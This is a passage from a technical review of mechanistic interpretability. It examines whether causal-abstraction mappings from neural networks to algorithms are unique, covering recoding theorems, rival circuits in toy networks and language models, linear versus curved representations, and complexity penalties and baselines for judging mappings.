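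Geiger and colleagues reply that a claim of implementation can be true without explaining much. They find it hard to imagine what we could ask for beyond a true claim if we only wanted to understand one network at one moment, on a fixed list of inputs. But we almost always want more, because we see a small sample of what a system does and want to know what it will do in other cases or after more training. The task itself is usually open-ended too.

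A child who solves the hierarchical equality task with shapes and faces by comparing each pair and then comparing the results should also solve it with arrows that point up or down, as long as she can tell them apart. If she fails, we would conclude that she had never learned the general procedure. A recoding built as a lookup table for shapes and faces has no entry for arrows, so we can't use it to predict how she would do with them. According to Geiger and colleagues, a mapping leads to good predictions when the states it identifies are native to the way the system works.

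This reply keeps the definition but makes "implements" a very weak word. A researcher who says that a network implements an algorithm usually means to rule out rival algorithms for the same task. If the network implements every rival too, the researcher has to make the stronger claim in different words, perhaps by saying that this algorithm explains what the network does and the rivals don't. And according to Geiger and colleagues, what makes an explanation good depends partly on the goals and background of the people who want it.

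### What the theorem leaves standing

The theorem weakens the case for uniqueness most. The two researchers with the six-object network already had rival procedures that both passed, but such cases might have been rare. With an unrestricted admissible class, every correct procedure that fits the network passes. This doesn't depend only on infinite lookup tables, since a RevNet of moderate size was enough to make rival procedures pass on networks trained to follow just one.

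Once we fix the network, the algorithm and the map, it is still a fact whether a given swap produces the predicted answer. For example, the algorithm that copies the first object scored about 50 per cent, and that score did not depend on what anyone hoped to find. Even if we allow every recoding, there is a definite answer to whether a network implements an algorithm, though under the theorem's assumptions that answer is always yes.

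Definite answers can be informative when the mapping is narrower. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) mention overly permissive causal abstractions as one reason to ask which claims about a network an experiment can establish. In their work on language models, they swap the outputs of whole attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words, without learning a recoding. They then ask how small a set of heads can carry the answer.

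They also calculate how many trials it takes to establish such a claim. Let α be the accepted risk of certifying a false claim. Let D* be the average information per trial, under the best choice of trials, for distinguishing the actual network from the nearest one that would make the claim false. A method that is sure to certify the true claim needs at least log(1/α)/D* trials on average. With α at 0.05 and D* at 0.01, that is about 300 trials. If D* is zero, no number of trials is enough.

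In seven language models, He and colleagues certified 220 of the 223 circuit claims they tested. Two of the models recalled facts with perfect accuracy, but one needed exactly two attention heads to carry the answer and the other needed exactly three. Once the unit of intervention is fixed, an experiment can reveal differences between networks that perform equally well on a task.

The theorem assumes that all invertible recodings are admissible, so it doesn't refute the view that a network gives us reason to prefer some of them. It does show that if we have no such reason, we can map any network to any algorithm.

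*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, October 2026) makes this dependence more precise. It proves that if we already know which blocks of coordinates belong to which concepts, we can recode each block internally in any invertible way, and reorder the coordinates, without spoiling any constructive abstraction built on those blocks. Any other recoding spoils at least one such abstraction. For example, if we replace two binary coordinates x1 and x2 with XOR(x1, x2) and x2, setting x1 to 0 becomes copying the second new coordinate into the first. That is no longer a hard intervention, because the value it sets depends on the current state.

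The recodings in Sutter and colleagues' proof fall outside the harmless class because they write a code for the whole layer into every coordinate. So if something about a network determined the right blocks, an investigator could recode freely within them and the theorem would no longer apply. But Zaghw and colleagues take the blocks as given.

Whether a mapping's correctness depends on the investigator's purpose is a separate question. If every recoding is allowed, the same mappings count as correct for an investigator who wants to steer the network and for one who wants to predict it. Purpose can make a difference only by ruling out some recodings.

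## How many correct mappings one network admits

The theorem about recodings relies on very flexible maps. But even if an investigator must match each high-level variable with a group of units, without recoding anything, more than one answer may be correct. The explanation is then not *identifiable*. Two different algorithms may both fit the network, or one algorithm may fit it in two different places.

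Méloux and colleagues looked for both kinds of failure in networks small enough that they could check almost every possibility. They followed two strategies that researchers use on larger networks. In the *circuit-first* strategy, researchers first find a part of the network that does the task on its own, then work out what each unit in it computes. Such a part is also called a circuit, but it is not a logic circuit like M. In the *algorithm-first* strategy, they start with an algorithm and look for units that act as its variables, as in DAS.

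### Every explanation of a small network

One of their networks has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and an output that gives the XOR of the inputs. For the circuit-first strategy, they tested every possible part of the network with all other units and connections deleted, and found 85 circuits that computed XOR without a mistake. Within each circuit, they went through the units layer by layer, looking for logic gates that fitted each unit's activations. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 complete interpretations, or about 45,500 in all.

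A second XOR network of the same size has many interpretations because its units' activations can be divided into 0s and 1s at different points. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one of its circuits. For one unit in the first layer, a cut at 0.321 separates the input 0, 0 from the other three, so the unit computes "neither". A cut at −0.003 separates 1, 1 from the other three, so the unit computes "not both". Another unit in the same layer can be divided in the same two ways. In twelve of the interpretations the first unit computes "not both" and the second computes "neither", and in the other twelve they swap roles. Shagrir's electrical gate had the same ambiguity, since it computed AND or OR depending on which voltages counted as 1.

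For the algorithm-first strategy, the team tried to match the variables of two XOR algorithms with every group of units in the first network. They counted a mapping if its IIA was perfect and no other mapping was more inclusive. They found 159 of these *minimal* mappings, including some for each algorithm.

They tested the second network against all 56 formulas for XOR that they could build from "and", "or" and "not" within a set depth. Four had perfect mappings. One of these four fits the network in two places. It computes "at least one" and "not both", and outputs 1 if both results are true. Its "not both" always maps to the same unit, but "at least one" maps equally well to either of the other two units in the first layer.

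However, some of the variety is only notational. Another of the four formulas computes "neither" and "both", and outputs 1 if both results are 0. This is the previous formula with 0 and 1 swapped in each intermediate result, and it maps to the same units. The remaining two formulas differ from each other in the same way. If such a swap does not make a new explanation, the four formulas are two algorithms and the raw counts include some duplicates. Removing the duplicates would still leave more than one explanation.

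### More units and more tasks

Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on many networks trained to compute a single logic gate, with two to five units in each hidden layer. Larger networks had far more explanations.

| Strategy | Median with two units per layer | Median with five units per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit-first | 38 | 910,000 |
| Algorithm-first | 8 | 3,700 |

These medians leave out networks for which the search found no explanation. The circuit-first figures are too low, because the team had time to test only circuits that omit more than 30 per cent of the network. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect minimal mapping, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

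Adding random noise to the training inputs cut the average number of circuits from about 52 to 29, but it raised the total number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000. The number of mappings hardly changed. Training one network on several tasks did more to reduce the number of explanations. In networks with three units per layer, that number fell as the team increased the number of gates the network had to compute from one to four, with no clear change beyond four. The team had expected a fall because a network with more tasks has less spare capacity for each.

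They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from handwritten 1s. Its first layers reduce a 784-pixel image to three numbers, and its last layers turn these into an answer. They found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers alone. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could combine with each of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209. But the part they searched was about the size of the XOR network, so this is weak evidence about how large networks behave.

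### Two pathways that each suffice

Rival explanations can arise from *overdetermination*, which occurs when several causes are each enough to produce the same effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. A network has one input X, which is 0 or 1. Two units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. The table compares the network with the circuits a researcher might propose. Each circuit fixes the units it leaves out at 0, and interventions on those units have no effect.

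| Units kept | Output for X = 0 | Output for X = 1 | X = 0, A fixed at 1 | X = 0, B fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (the whole network) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the researcher checks only the ordinary outputs, the first three rows all pass. Preferring the smallest circuit excludes the first row but leaves a tie between A and B. Swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged but turns one explanation into the other, so both must get the same score for simplicity, elegance or anything else that depends only on the network's structure. A researcher who prefers A has to appeal to something outside that structure, such as the order in which someone numbered the units.

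The last two columns do show which circuit is correct. Fixing A at 1 while X is 0 amounts to an interchange intervention, since A is 1 whenever X is 1. Only the circuit with both units predicts the results of both interventions, and the preference for small circuits had excluded it. Méloux and colleagues are also wary of relying on simplicity, and ask whether one extra unit is a good enough reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation.

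Adding more interventions can only reduce the number of explanations that fit perfectly. In the example it was obvious which interventions would separate the candidates, but in a large network two pathways may overlap on some inputs and not on others, so researchers don't know in advance where to intervene. *Underspecification* is a different problem, in which many explanations fit because the investigator allows ones that are too flexible. The usual remedy is to allow fewer explanations.

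### When two mappings really differ

Counting correct mappings requires a rule for when two of them are the same. The theorem of Zaghw and colleagues supplies part of this rule, since there is little reason to count two mappings separately if they differ only by a harmless recoding inside each block. In an experiment, the team used such recodings to carry edits from one small trained network to four others. Each network had its own coordinates for the same two concepts, but an edit to a concept had nearly the same effect in all five once it was translated block by block.

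Recoding x1 and x2 as XOR(x1, x2) and x2 mixes two blocks and leaves the two concepts without separate cells, but some recodings mix blocks and still preserve the high-level model. Suppose there are four binary coordinates, and the high-level model records only whether x1 and x2 differ and whether x3 and x4 differ. Flipping both x1 and x2 whenever x3 is 1 mixes the blocks {x1, x2} and {x3, x4}, but it preserves this model because it doesn't change whether x1 and x2 differ. It would not preserve a model that kept the separate values of x1 and x2. Whether a recoding yields a different explanation can therefore depend on how much detail the high-level model keeps.

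Another approach is to compare the algorithms themselves. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) defines two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Whether two explanations are the same then depends on which maps are admissible, as the example of the two researchers with the six-object network shows. With linear maps, their procedures are different explanations, because the network that Sutter and colleagues trained on her procedure did not fully match his. If every recoding is admissible, any network that meets the theorem's conditions for both procedures implements both, and the difference between them disappears.

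No one can examine every network that implements an algorithm, so Sun and Toneva use samples. They take two networks and make variants of each by altering parts outside the circuit that does the task. They check whether each variant's activations are more similar to those of its own original or to those of the other network. They measure similarity by how well a linear function converts one set of activations into the other. Their score, *congruity*, is 1 if the two outcomes are equally common and 0 if every variant is more similar to its own original.

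They tested the score on six known procedures for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the procedures sort the list first, and two count. With 100 networks for each procedure, average congruity was 0.43 within the sorting group but only 0.01 between sorting and counting. They also compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task with two names. Earlier studies suggested that the two families solve this task with different circuits. Congruity averaged 0.13 between the families, and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. The method can detect such differences without anyone stating what the algorithms are. But someone has to find the circuit first, and the similarity measure again rests on the assumption that only linear recodings matter.

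### Rival circuits in language models

The exhaustive searches used toy networks with a handful of units, so the results might not apply to language models. Méloux and colleagues accept this, but think anyone who expects the problem to vanish in larger networks should show why. Several groups tested larger models in 2026. They couldn't enumerate every circuit, so most searched for rival circuits instead.

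In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that could do the task with two names while all other connections were set to zero. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. They found two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that always preferred the right name and shared only 96 connections. After 20 searches, only 11 connections belonged to every circuit.

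Three of those 11 connections formed a circuit that was right 86.7 per cent of the time. The full model did not need all three. Removing any one of them left its accuracy at 99.8 per cent or more, but removing any two reduced its accuracy to about 31 per cent.

Chen and colleagues attribute the rival circuits to the way a language model adds up contributions from its parts. There are tens of thousands of connections to choose from, so many different selections have almost the same total. A small difference in the total doesn't change the answer as long as the right name is ahead by a clear margin. They prove that rival circuits exist under some assumptions, including that contributions add up roughly linearly.

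If this explanation is right, requiring more of a circuit than preferring one name to another should reduce the number of rivals. With a different search method, the least similar pair of circuits shared 6 per cent of their combined connections when the circuits only had to get the name right, and 34 per cent when they had to reproduce the model's probabilities for its whole vocabulary. The small networks also had fewer explanations when they had more to compute.

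The ordinary model may also not use all these circuits, because setting every other connection to zero can put the network into a state that no input produces. As in the dispute about dormant pathways, a part that can perform the task in that state may contribute little under normal conditions.

Even if a network uses two different circuits, both may carry out the same algorithm. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which a model sees A B C D, and later A B C, and has to produce D. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using common tokens for some and rare tokens for others. Connections that appeared only in the circuits for one token group also improved performance on the others, even though the circuits had appeared to specialise in common or rare tokens. Swapping internal states between common and rare tokens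 did not harm performance. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance.

As a check, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models to follow two rules that used different parts of the network, and their method detected the difference. They conclude that a search for circuits returns one of a set of interchangeable circuits. Their circuits had a large common core, while Chen and colleagues found almost none. The penalty for overlap cannot fully explain this discrepancy, because the circuits from 20 searches without it still shared only 20 connections. The tasks and search methods also differed, and a connection shared by most circuits need not belong to all of them.

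Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied individual units in three models with between one and two billion weights. One question led from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to the answer, the villain Scar. When Yavuz copied in the activations of twelve units from a run on a simpler question, whose answer was Simba, the model preferred Simba to Scar. Twelve units have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. For some questions of this type where copying all twelve units changed the model's preference, two subsets with no unit in common could each change it too. This was true of 3 of 10 questions for Qwen3, 7 of 10 for Llama 3.2 and 7 of 8 for Gemma 3.

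Such alternatives existed in 13 of 15 cases where the model had only a modest preference for the right answer, but in only 4 of 13 where its preference was strong. Yavuz treats this pattern as exploratory, having chosen the cutoff between modest and strong after seeing some of the results. The pattern makes sense, however, because many different small changes can reverse a close decision. Finding two sets of units that can each change an answer therefore doesn't always mean that the model has two mechanisms for producing it.

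The number of rival mappings also depends on the size of the parts a researcher considers. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole components, such as MLP blocks, are similar from one example of a task to the next but not specific to the task. Circuits made of individual units are specific to the task but vary from example to example.

All these experiments concern where a computation takes place. They provide good evidence that language models have many adequate circuits for one task, but much less evidence that rival algorithms fit the same model under simple mappings. The clearest evidence for the second claim still comes from the small networks.

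### Stricter tests and rival theories

Perhaps the small networks have so many explanations only because the test is too weak. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect IIA falls short of full causal abstraction, which also requires an account of the parts an explanation leaves out. Their version of IIA changes one high-level variable at a time, whereas a constructive abstraction must also be correct when several change together. A stricter test would not add explanations, and in the network with units A and B, extra interventions left only one. It is unclear how many of the 159 mappings would pass such a test. But stricter interventions can't guarantee uniqueness on their own, because the theorem about unrestricted recodings already uses the full definition of abstraction.

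A unique answer is sometimes possible. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves that a particular search algorithm identifies a correct high-level model when a few hidden factors carry the influences between low-level variables. Roughly, each factor must have some variables that influence only that factor and some that only that factor influences. This strong condition may not hold in networks that spread each piece of information over many units. Even a unique answer wouldn't be enough, because a method may uniquely recover a feature that the model doesn't compute with, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out.

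Another response is that mature sciences do not require unique explanations. Méloux and colleagues mention classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations use different basic quantities but make identical predictions. If physicists can accept both, interpretability researchers might also accept several explanations of one network.

The comparison with mechanics fits some pairs of mappings better than others. For most ordinary mechanical systems, a standard procedure converts one formulation into the other, so the two are arguably one theory in two notations. The same can be said of the XOR formulas that differ only by swapping 0 and 1. But the claim that one unit computes "at least one" differs in more than notation from the same claim about another unit.

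Those two claims are still compatible. Each is a prediction about what will happen when someone changes a particular unit, and both can be true. Two perfect mappings can't disagree about the result of the same swap, because at least one of them would then be wrong about the network. The mappings conflict only if a researcher also claims that one of them gives *the* algorithm the network uses.

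## Which mappings should be allowed

A researcher who says that a mapping gives *the* algorithm a network uses has to reject other mappings that pass the same tests. Researchers usually do this by restricting in advance which mappings are allowed, which excludes most rivals. The remaining mapping is privileged only if something in the network supports that restriction.

### Units, directions and curves

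Sutter and colleagues describe three hypotheses about how networks store information, each of which suggests a different class of allowed mappings. Under the *privileged basis hypothesis*, information is stored in the individual units, so a mapping may group units but not recode them. Under the *linear representation hypothesis*, each piece of information has its own direction, plane or larger flat subspace in a layer's activation space, so a mapping may rotate that space before grouping its dimensions. Under the *non-linear representation hypothesis*, information may lie on curves or in scattered regions, so separating it may require allowing any invertible recoding.

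There is some reason to treat units differently from other directions, because ReLU acts on each unit separately, so what the network computes depends on which directions are units. In 2015 Andrej Karpathy found a unit in a small language model that tracked whether the text was inside quotation marks. But the trained equality network spread its comparisons over many units, so a search through whole units missed them.

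The main argument for linear maps is that each unit starts by taking a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, so it depends only on that layer's position along one direction. In the small equality network, for example, the second layer depends on h1 and h2 only through their sum. Geiger and colleagues point out that neuroscientists similarly reason that if a weighted sum of neural activity recovers some information, other parts of the brain can probably use it too. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) adds that language models regularly rescale their activations, which may favour storing information in directions.

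However, the weighted sum is only the first step of reading. ReLU and later layers can combine several sums to compute something no single sum could. The small network does this when it computes whether x1 and x2 are equal. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) therefore separates the claim that a layer stores features linearly from the claim that later computation can read them linearly, and finds a gap between what linear and non-linear reading can achieve. It also proves that a layer can hold exponentially more linearly readable features than it has units, so a rotation can't give each of those features its own coordinate.

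### Three apparent exceptions

In 2024 Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained small networks to repeat a sequence of symbols and found what they called "onion" representations. As Geiger and colleagues explain, a vector's direction encodes the symbol's identity, and its order of magnitude encodes the symbol's place in the sequence. For example, if the first symbol adds 1 along its direction, the second adds 0.1, and the third adds 0.01, then the sequence "cat, dog, cat" gives 1.01 along the cat direction and 0.1 along the dog direction.

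We can recover the whole sequence from these two numbers, but the symbols in every place share the same directions, just as all the digits of a number share one point on a ruler. So a researcher who allows only rotations can't isolate the symbol in second place, even though the network stores and uses it.

In a language model trained on the moves of Othello games, whether the code for the board counted as linear depended on which high-level variable researchers looked for. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues looked for whether each disc was black or white and concluded that the model represented the board non-linearly, which made it another apparent exception to linear representation. Neel Nanda and colleagues then looked for whether each disc belonged to the player about to move, and found a linear representation. A disc's colour depends on both whether it belongs to that player and whose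 turn it is, and combining the two is an XOR, which no single weighted sum can compute.

Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle. A circle needs two coordinates, so no single direction encodes the day, but a rotation can isolate the plane that contains the circle. This is a counterexample to the linear hypothesis only if the hypothesis requires one direction per concept. Sutter and colleagues cite the work as evidence of non-linear encoding. Geiger and colleagues classify the same features as linear but multi-dimensional, and write that there is no known case of a pretrained large language model realising a causal variable non-linearly.

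*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes the strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent all their features as directions, from the weak version, that they represent some features this way. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* judges a strong version "almost certainly false" for language models but finds plenty of evidence that directions approximate some features well. According to the survey, evidence that one feature is linear doesn't justify the same claim about another. Anyone who searches only linear maps therefore needs a reason that applies to the variable they are looking for.

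### Why some codes are straight and others curved

Such a reason might come from how networks learn. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) consider a network whose inputs are red and blue squares and circles. Subtracting the average activations for red circles from those for red squares gives a direction for shape. The same subtraction for blue objects gives a second direction for shape. α, the cosine of the angle between the two directions, is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular.

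For a simplified network without ReLU, they proved that training ends with

α = (1 − √(ν_in · ν_out)) / (1 + √(ν_in · ν_out))

Here ν_in is the variation in the inputs that depends on the combination of shape and colour, divided by the variation that depends on shape alone. ν_out is the same ratio for the target outputs. If both ratios are 0.25, α is 0.6. If either is 0, α is 1, so a task with separate target outputs for shape and colour produces a perfectly linear code. In practice, networks seldom reach an α of 1. When Yang and colleagues trained a deep image network, α rose and fell during training and levelled off well below 1.

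On this account, linearity is a matter of degree and depends on the training data and the task. It is therefore a fact about the network, but one that applies to each concept separately.

Curved codes can have an equally good explanation. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) observe that how often two months appear near each other in text depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. They prove that a simple model trained on these co-occurrence counts places the months on a closed loop, and they find the same shape in large language models. When they remove every sentence that mentions two months, word models still place the months on a loop, because many other words also vary with the season. Years form an open, rippled curve. A linear probe can still read the year from it, so finding a direction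 that predicts the year doesn't show that the code is straight.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested whether the network's behaviour depends on these curves. They gave the language model Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is four days after Monday?", averaged the activations for each answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then moved the activations from one day to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line.

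The model's most probable answer passed through the days in order along the curve, but jumped between days that are not neighbours along the straight line. The jumps make sense geometrically. If the seven days were evenly spaced on a circle, the point halfway between Monday and Thursday would be less than a quarter of the way from the centre to the edge, too near the centre for any day to stand out. The table gives the total distance between the model's outputs along each path and its normal outputs, so lower is better.

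| Task | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar failure for a model whose predictions follow a bell curve. Moving the activations in a straight line shifted the average prediction as intended but also made the predictions much more spread out.

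These results are a smaller problem for interchange interventions than for steering. Copying both of the plane's coordinates from one run to another moves the activations directly from one point on the circle to another. A rotation that isolates the plane is therefore sufficient for interchange interventions. Treating the plane's two axes as separate variables would be a mistake, though, because copying only one coordinate usually moves the activations off the circle.

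### Charging for complexity

A researcher could allow any map, including non-linear ones, but penalize complicated maps. A high IIA would then count for less if it required a complicated map, since the map may be doing some of the computing instead of the network.

Researchers had the same argument about probes and, according to Sutter and colleagues, never settled it. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks*, in which every word gets an arbitrary label. A probe can succeed at such a task only by memorising, so its accuracy on the control task shows how much of its accuracy on the real task to discount. In 2020 Elena Voita and Ivan Titov measured *description length*, the number of bits needed to send the correct labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. Tiago Pimentel and colleagues argued that the most accurate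 probe is the best one for measuring how much information the activations contain. In another paper they proposed reporting accuracy at every level of probe complexity. Pimentel later helped prove the theorem about unrestricted recodings.

Agreeing on a penalty is hard. For example, suppose a network checks whether a list contains duplicates. Under one mapping, the network sorts the list, and under another, it counts the items.

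| | Sorting | Counting |
|---|---|---|
| IIA | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Adjustable numbers in the map | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Layers in the map | 4 | 1 |
| IIA minus 0.005 per 1,000 numbers | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| IIA minus 0.02 per 1,000 numbers | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| IIA minus 0.02 per layer | 0.82 | 0.92 |

The network is the same in every row, but counting scores best with a small penalty on the number of parameters in the mapping, sorting scores best with a larger penalty, and counting scores best again when the penalty is on the number of layers instead.

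Description length removes one of these choices, because it measures both errors and complexity in bits. Suppose each adjustable number takes one bit to describe. Recording which swaps the mapping gets wrong takes about 0.47 bits per swap for sorting and 0.33 for counting. With 10,000 swaps, sorting has the shorter description, at about 6,700 bits against 9,300. With 100,000 swaps, counting is shorter, at about 38,700 bits against 48,900. The number of bits needed to describe the mapping itself is fixed, so it matters less as the number of swaps grows. In most sciences the supply of data limits this effect, but here the researcher can run as many swaps as the computing budget allows.

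The method penalises a lookup table more as inputs are added, because each new input needs a new entry. It is much less effective against a compact map that has learned to compute the answer, such as one that compares the objects itself.

Reporting accuracy at every level of complexity makes a complexity penalty unnecessary. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments on the largest Pythia model, a map with eight layers scored almost perfectly throughout training, but maps with one or two layers did so only later. Training therefore made the variable easier to extract, however heavily one penalizes each layer. But if one mapping is more accurate with simple maps and another is more accurate with complicated ones, one can't tell from the scores which to prefer.

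Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that neural networks tend to learn compact solutions, and suggest that an efficient learner may find the same short algorithms that people would use to describe the task. This is a reason to expect simple algorithms, but it supports simple maps only if the researcher's measure of complexity matches how easily the network can compute something. Rotations are simple by that standard because the next layer can absorb a rotation into its weights without extra computation, whereas undoing an eight-layer map might take several additional layers.

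### Comparison with random networks

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity predicted the emotional content, because it made no correction for the number of spots tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes similar false discoveries in neural networks and proposes a test for them:

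1. Apply the interpretability method to the trained network and record its score, such as a probe's accuracy or an IIA.
2. Make B networks of the same design with random weights.
3. Apply the whole method to each of them, including any search or training.
4. Count the random networks that score at least as high as the trained one, and call this number k.
5. Calculate p = (1 + k)/(B + 1).

A small p means that random networks rarely do as well. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

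The paper tries this on probes that predict from BERT's activations whether a film review is positive. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on random versions of BERT. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random versions. Results were better for a probe that predicts a place's location from its name, using the activations of a Pythia model with 160 million weights. Here the random networks kept the trained model's initial encoding of words, which already contained much information about location. The probe explained about 45 per cent of the variation in location from that encoding alone, and about 38 per cent after random layers had processed it. Probes on the trained layers did better than probes on the random ones, by a clear margin at the end of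 the network.

A baseline of this kind can remove findings that come from the method or from information already in the input. It can also reject a true claim, because a network might well use information that it didn't have to compute. The part-of-speech result doesn't mean that BERT's other layers lack part-of-speech information, as the paper points out, since much of it is available in the encoding of the words and survives random processing.

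The test also can't decide between the sorting and counting maps if both beat their random baselines, which is why the paper calls it "a low bar." If a map is so flexible that it also scores perfectly on random networks, as the eight-layer maps did on Pythia, then p is 1 for every algorithm, and the researcher learns that the map is too flexible but not what the network does.

One could admit only maps that do much better on trained networks than on random ones. What this test shows depends on the baseline, which could be a network with all its weights randomised, one with a few layers randomised, or a partly trained one. If a map does better on the trained network than on one with fully random weights, training made a difference somewhere. Researchers can test whether the later layers contributed by using a baseline that keeps the trained word encodings. They have to decide which comparison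 matters, although the network determines the result of each one.

### New inputs and further training

A mapping that describes how a network works should predict what the network does on inputs that weren't used to find the mapping. It should also predict the network's mistakes. If a network solves a task with dollar prices but fails with Turkish lira, a good mapping should show where the computation goes wrong for lira prices.

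Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether causal variables inside a language model can predict when its answers will be correct. Their tasks included manipulating symbols, recalling facts and following instructions. In one method, *counterfactual simulation*, they checked whether the model realised an algorithm's key variables on a given input. In the other, *value probing*, they used the values of those variables to predict whether the answer would be correct.

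Huang and colleagues scored each method by how well it ranked correct answers above incorrect ones. Both methods did well on inputs like those used to develop them, and on unfamiliar kinds of input they did better than methods based on features chosen without regard to their causal role. According to Geiger and colleagues, the study used only linear maps, and the model succeeded, roughly, when it matched the new input to an algorithm it already had. The results are good evidence that causal variables help with prediction, but weaker evidence for linear maps in particular, because the comparison was with methods that ignored causal roles, not with methods that used more flexible maps.

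Yang and colleagues show more directly how linearity can help. Suppose a probe is trained to tell squares from circles using only red objects, then tested on blue ones. Under mild assumptions, its error rate is roughly Φ(−sα), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Here s measures how well separated blue squares and circles are, compared with the variation within each group, and α measures how closely the linear code for shape in blue objects matches the one in red objects. If s is 2 and α is 1, the probe is wrong about 2 per cent of the time. With the same s, the error rate is about 16 per cent if α is 0.5, and the probe does no better than chance if α is 0. So a linear map found in one setting carries over to another to the extent that the code is linear across both.

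New inputs can distinguish two variables only if the variables don't always change together in those inputs. Joshi and colleagues give the example of texts whose sentiment and topic always change together. A method trained on them may recover a mixture of the two, and more texts of the same kind won't reveal the problem.

How different the new inputs should be depends on how the network will be used. The small equality network implements M perfectly on binary inputs but fails on some real numbers. A test that includes real numbers therefore rejects a mapping that is correct for every input the network was built to handle. Researchers have reason to reject the mapping on these grounds only if they plan to use the network on more than binary inputs.

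Geiger and colleagues also want explanations to predict what a network will do after further training. Suppose a network compares each pair and then compares the results, and is then retrained to give the opposite answers. If the mapping to M identifies the variables the network uses, retraining might need to change only the last step, and the same coordinates should still hold the results of the two comparisons. We have no reason to expect this from a lookup table. But the outcome also depends on the training method, so a failed prediction could mean that the mapping was wrong or that training replaced an algorithm the mapping had described correctly.

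### Variables native to the network

Geiger and colleagues attribute good predictions to variables that are native to the system, but "native" is hard to define without circularity. If native variables are defined as those that lead to good predictions, calling them native doesn't explain why the predictions are good. Godfrey-Smith's appeal to physical similarity has a related problem.

A better definition might call a variable native if later layers read it. This excludes the idle variable D1 in the circuit M*, and we can check whether a variable qualifies without making predictions about new inputs. But the definition may not single out one set of variables. In the small equality network, let a be h1 + h2 and b be h3 + h4. The second layer reads a, b and the difference a − b, so all three qualify equally as native. Any two of them determine the third, so only two can be independent coordinates.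 Researchers need interventions to show that a and b work as the variables of M, and they need to have M in mind to design those interventions.

Another possibility is to look at how the network came to have the code. Karkada and colleagues avoid the circularity by predicting the loop of months from the statistics of text, before anyone checks whether the loop helps to control or predict a model. But they predict only how a model arranges the months, which doesn't establish that later layers use the arrangement.

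Wurgaft and colleagues come closest to combining the two ideas. Besides the curve in the activations, they fitted a curve to the model's output probabilities. Distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.99 for days of the week and 0.89 for months. When they measured the activation distances in straight lines instead, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.53. They then searched for activations that would make the outputs follow the output curve. The paths they found resembled the activation curve, scoring 0.77 for days of the week, where 1 would be a perfect match. A straight line scored 0.42. For ages the match was much looser, with a score of 0.47, compared with 0.24 for a straight line.

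This agreement is evidence that the curve is a property of the network, since the team didn't set up the search to follow it. However, they did restrict the search to 32 dimensions of the space in which they had fitted the activation curve. In another experiment, with a model that predicts video frames, they calculated the "output" probabilities from distances between activations, so some agreement between the two curves was guaranteed.

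The researchers also chose to look for days of the week, group the activations by the correct answer, use a particular layer, and count outputs as natural if they resembled the model's usual ones. Given those choices, the measurements gave them a reason to prefer a loop to a straight line, and an investigator with other aims would have to accept the same measurements. So a restriction can be privileged for a particular variable over a particular range of inputs, but none proposed so far is privileged for a whole network. The onion code requires a non-linear map, the ownership of Othello discs requires only a direction, and the days of the week require a plane for swapping one day for another or a curve for moving gradually between them.

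## Partial isomorphism between a network and a model

Researchers who test a mapping usually check a few variables on a limited range of inputs, so they don't find out what the network would do in most other cases. Some philosophers of science use a formal concept called *partial isomorphism* to describe a match between two things when part of the comparison is missing. They base it on a mathematical definition of two things having the same structure.

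### Parcels and hills

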